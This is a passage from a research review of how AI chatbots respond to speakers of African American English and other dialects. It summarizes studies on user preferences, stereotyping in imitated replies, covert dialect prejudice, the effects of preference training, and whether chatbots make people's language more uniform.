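Sandoval and colleagues had expected the models to do badly and found the results encouraging. On average, raters did not think any of the models' AAE would offend them, although they were close to neutral about Llama's tweets and leaned slightly toward calling them mockery.

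The first two columns are less reassuring, because raters found more AAE in GPT's text than in what Black speakers had said. They also tended to disagree that the real tweets contained any AAE features. A few lines of ordinary speech may contain no distinctive grammar, while a model told to write AAE may put some in every sentence. That would be over-accommodation, even if most raters didn't mind it here.

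The task is also very different from getting an answer from an assistant. The models were continuing another person's words, and a rater might accept a line as something a Black interviewee would say but find it odd coming from customer support.

### A chatbot that speaks AAE to the customer

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in that kind of role. They started with 100 ten-turn conversations written by a language model, 20 each from customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then each rewrote the chatbot's turns with a low, medium or high amount of AAE, which made nine AAE chatbots to compare with a standard one.

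Twelve university students rated the conversations on five-point scales. All of them had grown up around AAE and still used it often, in at least three settings such as with friends or at work. The standard chatbot scored best on every quality. Its lead was especially large on trustworthiness and on whether the students would like a chatbot in that role to speak to them that way. Chatbots that used more AAE generally scored lower.

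The students rated the chatbots with low or medium AAE about as inoffensive as the standard one, close to the top of the scale. The high-AAE chatbots scored worst, and Finch and colleagues suspect this was because those chatbots respelled words to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn on average. Some students also noticed that most of the chatbots sounded like a young man, although the models had instructions to write as a middle-aged woman.

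In one conversation, a woman is trying to find her husband at a motel. The original chatbot begins "I'm sorry, ma'am" and says there is no record of a reservation. An AAE version begins, "Look here, I done checked and ain't seein' no reservation like that." This version drops the apology and the *ma'am*, and "Look here" would be brusque from a receptionist in any variety. A student who rated this reply as less suited to the role may therefore have been objecting to the brusque tone rather than the dialect.

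The woman also writes in standard English, as all the users do, because Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's side. So the students were watching a chatbot use AAE with people who hadn't used it themselves, which is divergence in the terms of accommodation theory. We can't infer from the low ratings how AAE speakers would react if they wrote to an assistant in AAE and it answered in AAE.

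The results were different for speech. Eight students rated versions that software read aloud, and they rated standard English wording in an African American voice highest. It scored higher than the same wording in a standard American voice on every quality tested. When the wording included a little AAE, the African American voice still scored higher than the standard chatbot on warmth, similarity to the listener and overall preference. Heavy AAE again scored poorly.

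AAE speakers may therefore welcome an assistant that sounds like them without wanting it to adopt their grammar. This is tentative because there were only eight raters. The software also copied each voice from a single short recording, so the students may simply have liked one speaker better than the other.

### What people do as well as what they say

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) measured the behaviour as well as the opinions of 498 AAE speakers. Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered to help, in AAE for one video and in standard English for the other. Participants could take its answer or choose "I'll figure it out myself".

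They never saw the answers, only how the agents began them. These are some of the openings:

| Standard agent | AAE agent |
|---|---|
| "Good day, I would answer it's" | "A'ight, I'd say it's" |
| "Of course, I think it's" | "Fa sho, I feel like it's" |
| "Hello there, I'm somewhat confident it's" | "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" |

The main analysis covers the 399 people who said that the AAE agent definitely sounded like AAE and the standard one did not sound like it at all. They accepted help from the standard agent slightly more often, with an effect size ($d$) of 0.12. They also trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21). The two agents scored about the same on social presence, the feeling of being connected to whoever is on the other end.

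The gap was widest when participants had to say which agent they preferred ($d$ = 0.44). If that figure comes from a simple choice between the two, roughly 60 to 70 percent picked the standard agent, depending on how the researchers calculated $d$. Participants' behavior thus showed a much weaker preference than their stated answers did. Satisfaction with an agent was only loosely related to accepting its help, with correlations of 0.29 for the AAE agent and 0.38 for the standard one.

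It's also unclear which behaviour would have been better for the participants, since it may not be wise to accept an unseen answer from an agent that says it is "somewhat confident".

The openings are also flawed. GPT-4 translated them into AAE, and Basoah and colleagues kept those that at least four out of five online reviewers, who could be from any background, identified as AAE. This favours phrases that the general public recognizes as AAE, whether or not AAE speakers would use them. "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" looks like a mistake, because the habitual *be* doesn't suit a question about one watch in one video.

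The AAE openings are also much more casual ("A'ight" rather than "Good day"), so someone who wanted a businesslike assistant would have chosen the standard agent for that reason alone. A third agent that used casual standard English ("Sure, I'd say it's") would have helped separate preferences about formality from preferences about dialect.

The participants' explanations suggest that both mattered. They most often described the standard agent as easy to understand (78 comments) or formal (58). The most common theme for the AAE agent was that it resonated with them (44), and one person wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking." Fewer called it unnatural (17), unserious (13) or disrespectful (7). One participant disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

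In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang had no clear preference between a standard agent and one that used phrases modelled on RuPaul and other drag performers. They found the slang agent more frustrating but felt more connected to it. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" So people don't always reject an assistant that borrows their community's language. Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers may react differently because many learn the dialect at home as a first language, whereas people usually pick up queer slang later.

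### Wanting to be understood

Some people may mainly want an assistant to understand AAE, whether or not it writes any. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, Grammarly, ChatGPT and similar writing tools. Participants complained that autocorrect mangled their texts to friends. One expected her phone to change *fleek*, as in "on fleek" (perfect), to *flake*, and concluded that the software "wasn't built for us".

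The researchers then asked each participant to spend three minutes writing gossip as if texting a best friend. They pasted the result into ChatGPT and told it to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One participant wrote about a rumour that a rapper had died, and called the rapper's family "a lil sus". ChatGPT wrote that the rapper "ain't dead at all" and compared the situation to "one of them thriller movies". The participant had used plenty of slang and abbreviations, but not "ain't" or "them" in place of "those".

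One participant gave ChatGPT "A for effort". Another, a graduate student in informatics, thought the continuation she was given sounded like a 1970s film and called the attempt "almost disrespectful". She said AAE is "what my community uses and I can't identify with ChatGPT like that". But she said AI needs to understand AAE speakers and should perhaps answer them in AAE, as long as it avoids stereotypes. Two others said AAE would make the tools more inclusive.

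These views are compatible, since someone can want software to recognize her words, resent a clumsy imitation of them, and still be open to a good one. A survey that makes her choose one answer would miss most of this. An assistant that answered the theater message accurately in plain standard English would satisfy only the first wish.

### Dialect for users and dialect for assistants

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) surveyed linguists about their own native varieties of English. The study covers nine national varieties, including Irish, Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English. For each grammatical feature listed in eWAVE, a standard reference database on varieties of English, the linguists rated how common it is in their own variety and then said whether an AI model should use it.

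The linguists' answers for people and for models often differed. All of them said that people commonly use *like* as a filler ("Carol was, like, making lunch") but that a model shouldn't. They ruled out up to 90 percent of the listed features for models, depending on the variety. Oh and colleagues conclude that earlier work was wrong to use one set of grammatical features for both users and assistants, and report that comparisons of whole responses support the distinction.

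The 90 percent figure overstates how unusual assistants are. Many of the listed features are rare or old-fashioned even among speakers. The Irish reviewers, for example, flagged *thou* as archaic. The linguists' ratings of how common a feature is among users matched the database for only 34 percent of features, and their ratings for models matched for 16 percent, so much of the disagreement was with the database itself.

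In their data, Oh and colleagues kept local spelling and vocabulary on both sides of the conversation but wrote separate grammar rules for users and models. A model answering an Irish user could write *organise* and call a linen closet a *hot press*. This seems a sensible compromise for national varieties, but it would do much less for AAE, which is not among the nine varieties. AAE differs from standard American English largely in grammar and pronunciation, so an assistant that adopted a user's spelling and vocabulary but avoided colloquial grammar would sound nearly the same as before to an AAE speaker.

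### Who took part

The studies of AAE all probably missed some of the people with the most at stake. Sandoval and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and selected people by ethnicity and whether they grew up in the United States. They didn't require respondents to speak AAE, and some listed standard English as their only variety. Basoah and colleagues also used Prolific for their experiment and did screen for familiarity with the dialect, but nearly everyone passed (985 of the 1,007 people across both groups).

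Participants in the interview study were recruited through the lead researcher's social media, group chats and university channels. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all but one were under 35. The students who rated the chatbots in Finch and colleagues' study were the most likely to be regular AAE speakers, but there were only 12 of them, all from one university.

Anyone who signs up for such a study can read and fill in forms in standard English, so people who find it tiring or hard to follow are likely to be underrepresented. Those people might value replies in AAE more, or they might care more about practicing standard English, and we can't tell which from these samples.

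AAE speakers disagreed too much for any single answer to represent them. Twenty people wanted a household assistant to always use AAE, and 27 wanted it to never use AAE. A developer who followed the larger group's preference would be overriding the smaller group in the name of the same community.

### Do people prefer the standard because dialect costs them?

AAE speakers may favour standard English partly because other people have penalized them for using anything else. One participant in the video experiment wrote that the standard agent "sounds like an intelligent being", whereas the AAE agent didn't seem to know "proper English". This comment reflects standard language ideology, which disparages the participant's own dialect. Philosophers call wants that people have shaped to fit unfair circumstances "adaptive preferences", and some argue that such wants deserve less weight.

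Habit could have a similar effect. Nearly every assistant these people had used wrote standard English, so AAE from a machine was bound to seem strange at first. Finch and colleagues think preferences might change as people get used to more varied systems, and they call for studies to test this.

But discounting what people say they want on these grounds is somewhat disrespectful. A white professional who likes formal replies also acquired that taste from school and habit, and nobody proposes to correct for it. Telling an AAE speaker that she only thinks she wants standard English treats her as a worse judge of her own interests than the professional is of his. She may also be right about her interests. If an employer will think less of an email in AAE, she has good reason to want autocomplete to stick to standard English.

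Some objections to AAE from a chatbot also don't come from stigma. The student who couldn't identify with ChatGPT regarded AAE as belonging to her community and wasn't ashamed of it. She might object just as much if nobody looked down on it. In a survey, her answer could look the same as that of someone who considers AAE improper. In the video experiment, the researchers classed comments from only 8 of the 498 participants as calling the AAE agent improper. But people may not volunteer that view, and some who praised the standard agent as "professional" may have meant much the same.

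A person's stated preference is a good reason to answer that person the way they prefer, but much weaker evidence about anything else. It doesn't show that the penalty for AAE is fair, or what the same person would choose if the penalty disappeared. It also isn't enough for a developer to decide how an assistant should answer the next user, who may want a personal assistant to answer AAE with AAE, as 34 in 104 people did.

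## When does a reply demean or stereotype the user?

A reply in standard English can demean dialect speakers by talking down to them or misreading what they wrote. A reply in the user's dialect can demean them by exaggerating the dialect or making assumptions about who they are. The most direct evidence is native speakers' ratings of replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. Studies of newer models mostly test how the models judge people who write in a dialect, not how they reply to them.

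### Replies to ten varieties of English

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues collected about 50 informal messages by native speakers of each of ten varieties of English. The American and British messages were Reddit posts, the AAE ones were tweets, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and most of the rest were personal letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to each message. Two reviewers then counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies, and the table shows the averages of their counts.

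| Variety | Share kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| AAE | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

The British figure is misleadingly high. Nine of the ten British features survived in at least some replies, but eight of those nine are also normal in American English. Spelling is a better measure. British spelling appeared in 45 percent of British users' messages but only about 5 percent of the replies.

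In the other varieties, the replies kept mostly vocabulary from the letters. For example, one reply to a Kenyan letter repeated *nyama choma* (grilled meat). Nineteen of the Kenyan letters left out an article, as in "happy stay" for "a happy stay", but only one reply did.

### What the percentages compare

Native speakers then rated 879 replies on five-point scales. Some replies came from GPT-3.5 when it was told simply to respond, and the rest came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they were told to match the style and tone of the message.

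| Comparison | Stereotyping | Demeaning content | Comprehension | Condescension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's default replies: the eight other varieties against the two standard ones | 19% higher | 25% higher | 9% lower | 15% higher |
| GPT-3.5: imitating against default, all ten varieties | 9% higher | No clear change | 6% lower | No clear change |
| Imitating: GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, all ten varieties | 18% higher | No clear change | 10% higher | No clear change |

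These are differences in average ratings, so 19 percent more stereotyping doesn't mean that 19 percent of the replies contained a stereotype. If replies to standard English averaged 2.0 out of 5 for stereotyping (an invented figure), a rating 19 percent higher would be about 2.4.

The first row is the hardest to interpret, because speakers rated only the replies to their own variety. Nigerian raters scored replies to Nigerian letters, for example, and British raters scored replies to British Reddit posts. Part of the gap could come from some raters being stricter or some conversations being odder. For instance, a chatbot that answers a letter meant for a friend may seem condescending in any dialect. Raters also scored the replies to the eight varieties about 10 percent higher for respect, which is odd given the other results. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that some raters may have found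 standard English more respectful.

AAE speakers were an exception in that they rated the default replies no more stereotyping than American and British raters rated theirs. The replies to AAE were also among the least demeaning. OpenAI may have worked on AAE in particular, though nobody outside the company knows. AAE speakers did find the replies more condescending, as did speakers of the other seven varieties.

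The second and third rows are more reliable because the same groups of speakers rated both kinds of reply. When GPT-3.5 imitated the user, stereotyping rose and comprehension fell by similar amounts for standard and other varieties. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but they also stereotyped more. The 18 percent increase in stereotyping is for all ten varieties; it was 14 percent for the eight non-standard ones and 39 percent for American and British English. Imitation can evidently stereotype even speakers of high-prestige English.

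For the eight varieties, GPT-3.5's imitations scored 10 percent higher for stereotyping than its default replies. GPT-4's imitations scored 14 percent higher than GPT-3.5's imitations, and so roughly 25 percent higher than GPT-3.5's default replies. The study has no ratings of GPT-4's default replies, so it can't show whether GPT-4 stereotyped more in general or only when it imitated.

### How imitation becomes caricature

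A Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". A short reply can easily exaggerate a dialect, because people don't use their dialect's best-known features in every sentence.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted AAE features in interviews with 272 native speakers. They compared these with 1,000 interviews from each of three models told to play an African American man or woman from a particular city. The table shows how many sentences in every 10,000 contained each feature.

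| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ain't* | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Double negatives | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual *be* | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| *done* for completed actions | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

The people interviewed used habitual *be* in about one sentence in 340. A five-sentence reply that includes it once uses it more than 60 times as often. The comparison is rough because spoken interviews contain many very short sentences.

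A model can use dialect features in the wrong proportions even when it doesn't use too many overall. Gemma used *ain't* three times as often as the people did, but double negatives only about a third as often. GPT-4o-mini almost never used *ain't*, yet it left out *is* and *are* nearly twice as often as the people did. Low counts aren't necessarily mistakes, since the prompt didn't mention AAE and many Black Americans would give an interview in standard English.

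The content of the interviews was a bigger problem. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and found absent fathers, drug dealers, poverty, and basketball or the army as a way out, though the prompt had given only a race, a gender and a city. When they asked the same models for tweets in AAE, the topics were mostly unobjectionable. That prompt also suggested everyday topics such as music and friends, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results are consistent with the stereotypes coming more from the stated identity than from the grammar.

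Some of the exaggeration probably comes from the training text. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine texts from the C4 pretraining collection. The annotators thought 51 percent of the texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by native speakers, and those texts often exaggerated the dialect. About 12 percent of the documents shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. A model that learned AAE from parodies and rap lyrics could imitate their style even when a user asks about a budget.

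The problem extends beyond race to social class. In the 2026 study *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, four models continued Reddit and YouTube texts by people of different social classes. The models adapted their style only slightly, often produced a caricature, and imitated upper-class style best.

But models can write in a dialect without caricaturing it. The Black Americans in the study by Sandoval and colleagues did not, on average, find most models' short AAE continuations mocking.

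### Matching the words without guessing the person

Matching a user's grammar is different from guessing their race, class or nationality. A model can do either one without the other, as these invented replies to the theater message show:

| | No guess about the user | A guess about the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard English** | "Tell your sister the budget is gone, and look for a free show together." | "Budgeting is a challenge for many people in your community." |
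| **The user's dialect** | "Tell her the budget been canceled, and see if y'all can find a free show." | The same advice, plus slang the user never used and a suggestion to try a rap concert |

The two replies on the right stereotype the user for the same reason, and rewriting the first in AAE would not improve it. The reply at the bottom left uses only dialect forms from the user's message. Some AAE speakers might still dislike it, but it makes no claim about who they are.

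The guess is also often wrong. Many AAE features occur in other dialects, and plenty of white Southerners say *y'all*. A user who writes *colour* could be from Lagos, Sydney or Toronto. Even a correct guess gives the assistant no good reason to change its advice. The theater message is about a canceled budget, and the user's race has no bearing on how to find a free show.

Developers could check for such guesses by sending the same request in several dialects and comparing the advice. Comparing only the wording would not be enough, because a polite reply in standard English can still contain a different recommendation.

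### Prejudice that a polite answer can hide

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that linguists use to study people's attitudes. In the original "matched guise" experiments, listeners heard recordings in two dialects and rated the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues instead gave language models tweets in AAE and in standard English, followed by a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be". They then measured how probable each model made words such as *intelligent* and *lazy*. For a trait $t$ and pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association with AAE is

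$$q(t) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{AAE tweet})}{P(t \mid \text{standard tweet})}$$

A positive score means the trait is more probable after the AAE tweets. The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers call any negative associations covert. To measure overt associations, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits the models most strongly associated with African American English (AAE) were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. The models' associations were much more positive when the prompt named African Americans explicitly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives for African Americans were all positive, including "brilliant", while those for AAE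 speakers were all negative, including "lazy". Text with random errors and text in other dialects did not produce the same pattern, so general unfamiliarity with non-standard text does not adequately explain it.

The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they favored conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When asked to sentence a murderer, they preferred the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for AAE and 22.8 percent for standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the gaps show that the associations can affect the models' decisions.

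Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the overt associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones stayed about the same, at −1.15 and −1.03, so the gap between overt and covert prejudice widened. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that human feedback caused the change, since the two models also differ in other ways.

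### Retraining barely changed it

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They did the preference training themselves, on Llama 3 8B and a similar-sized Mistral model, and measured the associations before and after. The preference data came from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants.

Before preference training, Llama 3 associated AAE with both very flattering and very unflattering traits, and standard English with neutral ones. Training with DPO or either of two other preference methods left this unusual pattern largely intact.

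DPO raised the AAE association scores by 0.175 on average, which increased the probability of a typical trait after an AAE tweet, relative to a standard English one, by about 19 percent. But the shift was similar for good and bad traits, so it didn't make the model fairer. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, the shift was only 0.053, or about 5 percent. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes biases more rigid.

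They also tried preference data that GPT-3.5 translated into AAE. The basic pattern held again, though scores moved slightly further toward AAE when all the data was in AAE than when half was.

None of this shows that preference training can't reduce covert bias. The training data covered harmful requests, not equal treatment of dialects, and the researchers had the resources to train only a small set of added parameters. Direct attempts to reduce it have also had mixed results. When Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to give the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same ratings, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The results were even less consistent when the model was given both versions together.

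### Does naming the dialect help?

Naming the dialect made models more negative in German, although naming African Americans made the models in the Hofmann study more positive.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. Each model read about two writers, one using a dialect and one using standard German, and had to match them with two options, such as a careers stall for psychiatrists and one for farmworkers. The model saw either a sample of each person's writing or only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

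A score of 1 means the model always made the stereotypical choice, and 0 means it did so half the time. When GPT-5 Mini was given writing samples, it scored 0.91 on the choices about education, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated option about 95 percent of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task, labels and samples gave significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88 percent of those.

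These scores probably overstate the bias in ordinary use. The model had to send one writer to each stall, so even a slight bias could decide every case. The samples were also Wikipedia articles, which are an unusual source for dialects that people mostly speak.

Labels can make things worse in English too. Kondapally and colleagues found that when models compared two tweets, saying which was in AAE widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the small OpenAI model. Yet *Who Speaks Matters*, a study of hate-speech detection, found that dialect features changed models' decisions more often than a stated linguistic identity did. Whether the label or the dialect itself does more harm seems to depend on the task. Developers have had good reason to train models not to disparage Black people, but they may never have considered doing the same for Bavarian speakers.

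*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares how a user's stated identity and dialect affect a model's replies. Haq and Saldías gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL 2,219 unfinished sentences to complete on race, religion, politics and gender. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, Singaporean or White. In others, the instruction was in AAE, Singlish or standard English. Gemma failed to complete the task more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, and it seldom failed when the instruction was in dialect.

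The other differences were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to the Black profile were 0.005 less negative than those to the White profile, and replies to the AAE instruction were 0.006 more negative than those to the standard one. One answer about anarchism in Algeria ended by wishing the Black user good luck with his sales work, although the White and Singaporean users had the same job.

The study compares profiles with each other more reliably than it compares profiles with dialects, because the profiles also gave the user's gender and job, which the dialect prompts left out. It also used only one instruction for each dialect, and the AAE instruction included the garbled phrase "hit with a me".

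These results matter for any assistant that adapts to dialect. Many chatbots save facts about users for later conversations. A developer might have the assistant save "writes in AAE" so that it can adapt its replies, but the label would then be present in every later conversation, even where dialect is irrelevant. Saving a preference such as "use *y'all* and informal grammar" would avoid naming a group, though a model could still infer one.

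### What newer models do

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in a standard version and an AAE version. All 19 were less likely to call the AAE version professional, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also less likely to say that the writer was educated (by 69 points) or worth hiring (by 31 points).

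Many people would say that AAE doesn't sound professional, so a model that rates it as less professional might simply be reflecting that convention. The gap in judgments of intelligence is much harder to defend. Of the 19 models, 16 were less likely to call the AAE writer intelligent, by 18 points on average, even though the texts had the same content and differed only in dialect. Törnberg's AAE versions came from a list of dialect features, so real AAE might produce smaller or larger gaps.

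In a separate experiment, all 19 models favored Black-sounding names for hiring by about 3 points, so an audit that only swapped names would have missed the penalty for dialect.

A reply in standard English is poor evidence that a model has treated the user equally. The model could answer two users courteously in standard English but give one of them simpler explanations or suggest less ambitious jobs. However, a model that rates AAE writers as less educated won't necessarily give them worse advice, and Törnberg didn't test advice.

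The evidence for prejudiced judgements is now fairly up to date, but the evidence about replies is not:

| Finding | Original models | Tests on models from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies drop AAE features | GPT-3.5 | Repeated on five chatbots in October 2026 by Kou and colleagues, although most of these matched British spelling better |
| Speakers find default replies more demeaning and condescending | GPT-3.5 | None known |
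| Imitating the user increases stereotyping | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None known |
| Models judge AAE writers more harshly | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Repeated by Törnberg; Bui and colleagues found similar bias in German |
| Harsher verdicts in imaginary trials | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | None known |
| Preference training leaves covert bias in place | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then Llama 3 and Mistral | None known that compares a model before and after |

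The newest models tested for prejudice date from 2025. Newer ones may imitate dialects more accurately than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 understood users better than GPT-3.5 did and still stereotyped them more.

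## Does one default make people's own language more alike?

Chatbots give many people similar answers and tend to make the texts they polish more alike. They have also spread a few words that ChatGPT overuses into everyday speech. The evidence is strongest for the models' own replies. It is much less clear that chatbots wear away dialects, and none of the studies described here measures whether they have caused any dialect to lose features or speakers. These effects can occur separately, though discussions of homogenization, a measurable loss of variation in language, often treat them as one trend. For example, an assistant could give everyone the same advice about theater tickets without changing how anyone talks to their sister.

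### Models' own replies

A model's answers to the same prompt become much more alike after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics to story writing. They estimated how many distinct answers each set of 16 contained, using a score that counts close paraphrases as roughly one. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. The fine-tuning data affected how much of this drop came at each stage of post-training.

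Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a model that makes many different mistakes looks diverse. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10 percent of the drop in variety on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Stories lost 63 percent of their variety in meaning, yet a model acting as judge chose them over the base model's stories more than 97 percent of the time.

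The finished models' answers became more alike in meaning, but on most tasks their words and phrases stayed as varied as before or became more varied.

The grammar of model-written text seems to have narrowed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs that models wrote for *New York Times* headlines with the journalists' own, using a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to identify the constructions in each text. The journalists used the widest range of constructions, followed by base models from 2023 and then chat models such as GPT-4o. The newspaper's prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. About a third of its sentences had 15 or fewer tokens. The share was slightly higher for the base models, but only between 1 and 4 percent for the chat models.

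The prompts may explain part of this difference. The base models continued a text, but Gude and colleagues told the chat models to write as a professional journalist, in one paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions discourage fragments and very short sentences.

Newer models don't always have a narrower vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers. ChatGPT-4.5 wrote less than the older models but used a more diverse vocabulary, and its writing was less like people's than theirs was.

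These studies are not about dialect. A model could give 16 quite different answers to the theater message, all in standard American English. The evidence that replies are alike in dialect is that models match the user's dialect less after training, and that most of the training text is American.

### Text that people polish with AI

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. Its best-known result is that AI rewriting cut the variance of "writing complexity" by 21 to 50 percent. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026.

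The complexity score averages five features of a text:

- how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same
- how unpredictable the choice of words is
- how far apart grammatically linked words are
- the number of different words divided by the total
- how many words occur only once

Variance measures how much these scores differ from text to text. Suppose three stories score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and an AI's edits change the scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average stays the same, but the variance falls by 75 percent. Variance is calculated from squared distances from the average, so the published percentages are larger than the change in the distances themselves. A 50 percent fall in variance brings texts about 29 percent closer to the average, and a 21 percent fall brings them about 11 percent closer.

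The score barely reflects dialect. Changing "my sister, who keep dragging me" to "my sister, who keeps dragging me" removes an AAE feature but leaves the number of words and the distances between them unchanged. An editor could remove much of a user's dialect without affecting the variance. It could also reduce the variance by simplifying elaborate stories already in standard English.

The 21 to 50 percent comes from an experiment with 1,000 research abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories, all written before ChatGPT's release. Three models, now old, rewrote each text following various instructions. The table shows the change in variance for two of them, calculated from the published figures.

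| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, best grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, best grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, best grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

The pattern is fairly consistent, though Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when instructed to use the best grammar. The experiment measures only how the models change a text, because no writer could reject a suggestion or restore a favorite phrase.

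Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance of complexity declined in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it was already falling before the release, but then fell nearly three times as fast. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, though other changes in those years may also have contributed.

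They also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict the variance in later ones. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. Neither result is strong evidence. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each month's variance, although ChatGPT had been available for only two years when the data ended. The same approach left so little data for the news articles that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

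The trends also mix several kinds of change. A collection of stories might have become less varied because chatbots wrote more of them from scratch, because more people used chatbots to polish what they had written, or because more people had picked up a chatbot's style. Only the last would mean that people's own language had changed.

AI polishing can also hide a writer's traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess these traits from original texts, then tested them on AI-rewritten versions. When the classifiers guessed the age of members of Congress from their speeches, rewriting lowered the accuracy score from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing at random. The classifiers also guessed "older", "male" and "Democrat" more often for rewritten texts. However, a classifier trained on originals may do worse on any systematically altered text, so the rewritten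 speeches could still contain clues to age in a form it had not learned to recognize.

### What people say without AI

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed a chatbot's language, because nobody can paste a reply into an unscripted conversation. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of language models, such as *significant*, were becoming more common in machine learning conference talks as well as in papers. But speakers often prepare talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

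Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for spontaneous speech instead. Their July 2026 revision covers 737,083 hours of podcasts. They kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers and used a classifier to remove those that sounded scripted.

Researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said *delve* if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a synthetic control, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted to closely follow the use of *delve* before the release. The mix's later use served as the estimate. In science and technology podcasts, *delve* rose to about 44 percent above that estimate (plausible range 22 to 63 percent) between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was none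 in sports podcasts.

Then *delve* became a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. By April 2026, when the data ended, its use had dropped to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a sample from all categories. Use of other words, including *boast* and *meticulous*, remained elevated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. *Underscore*, another word that chatbots overuse, became less common.

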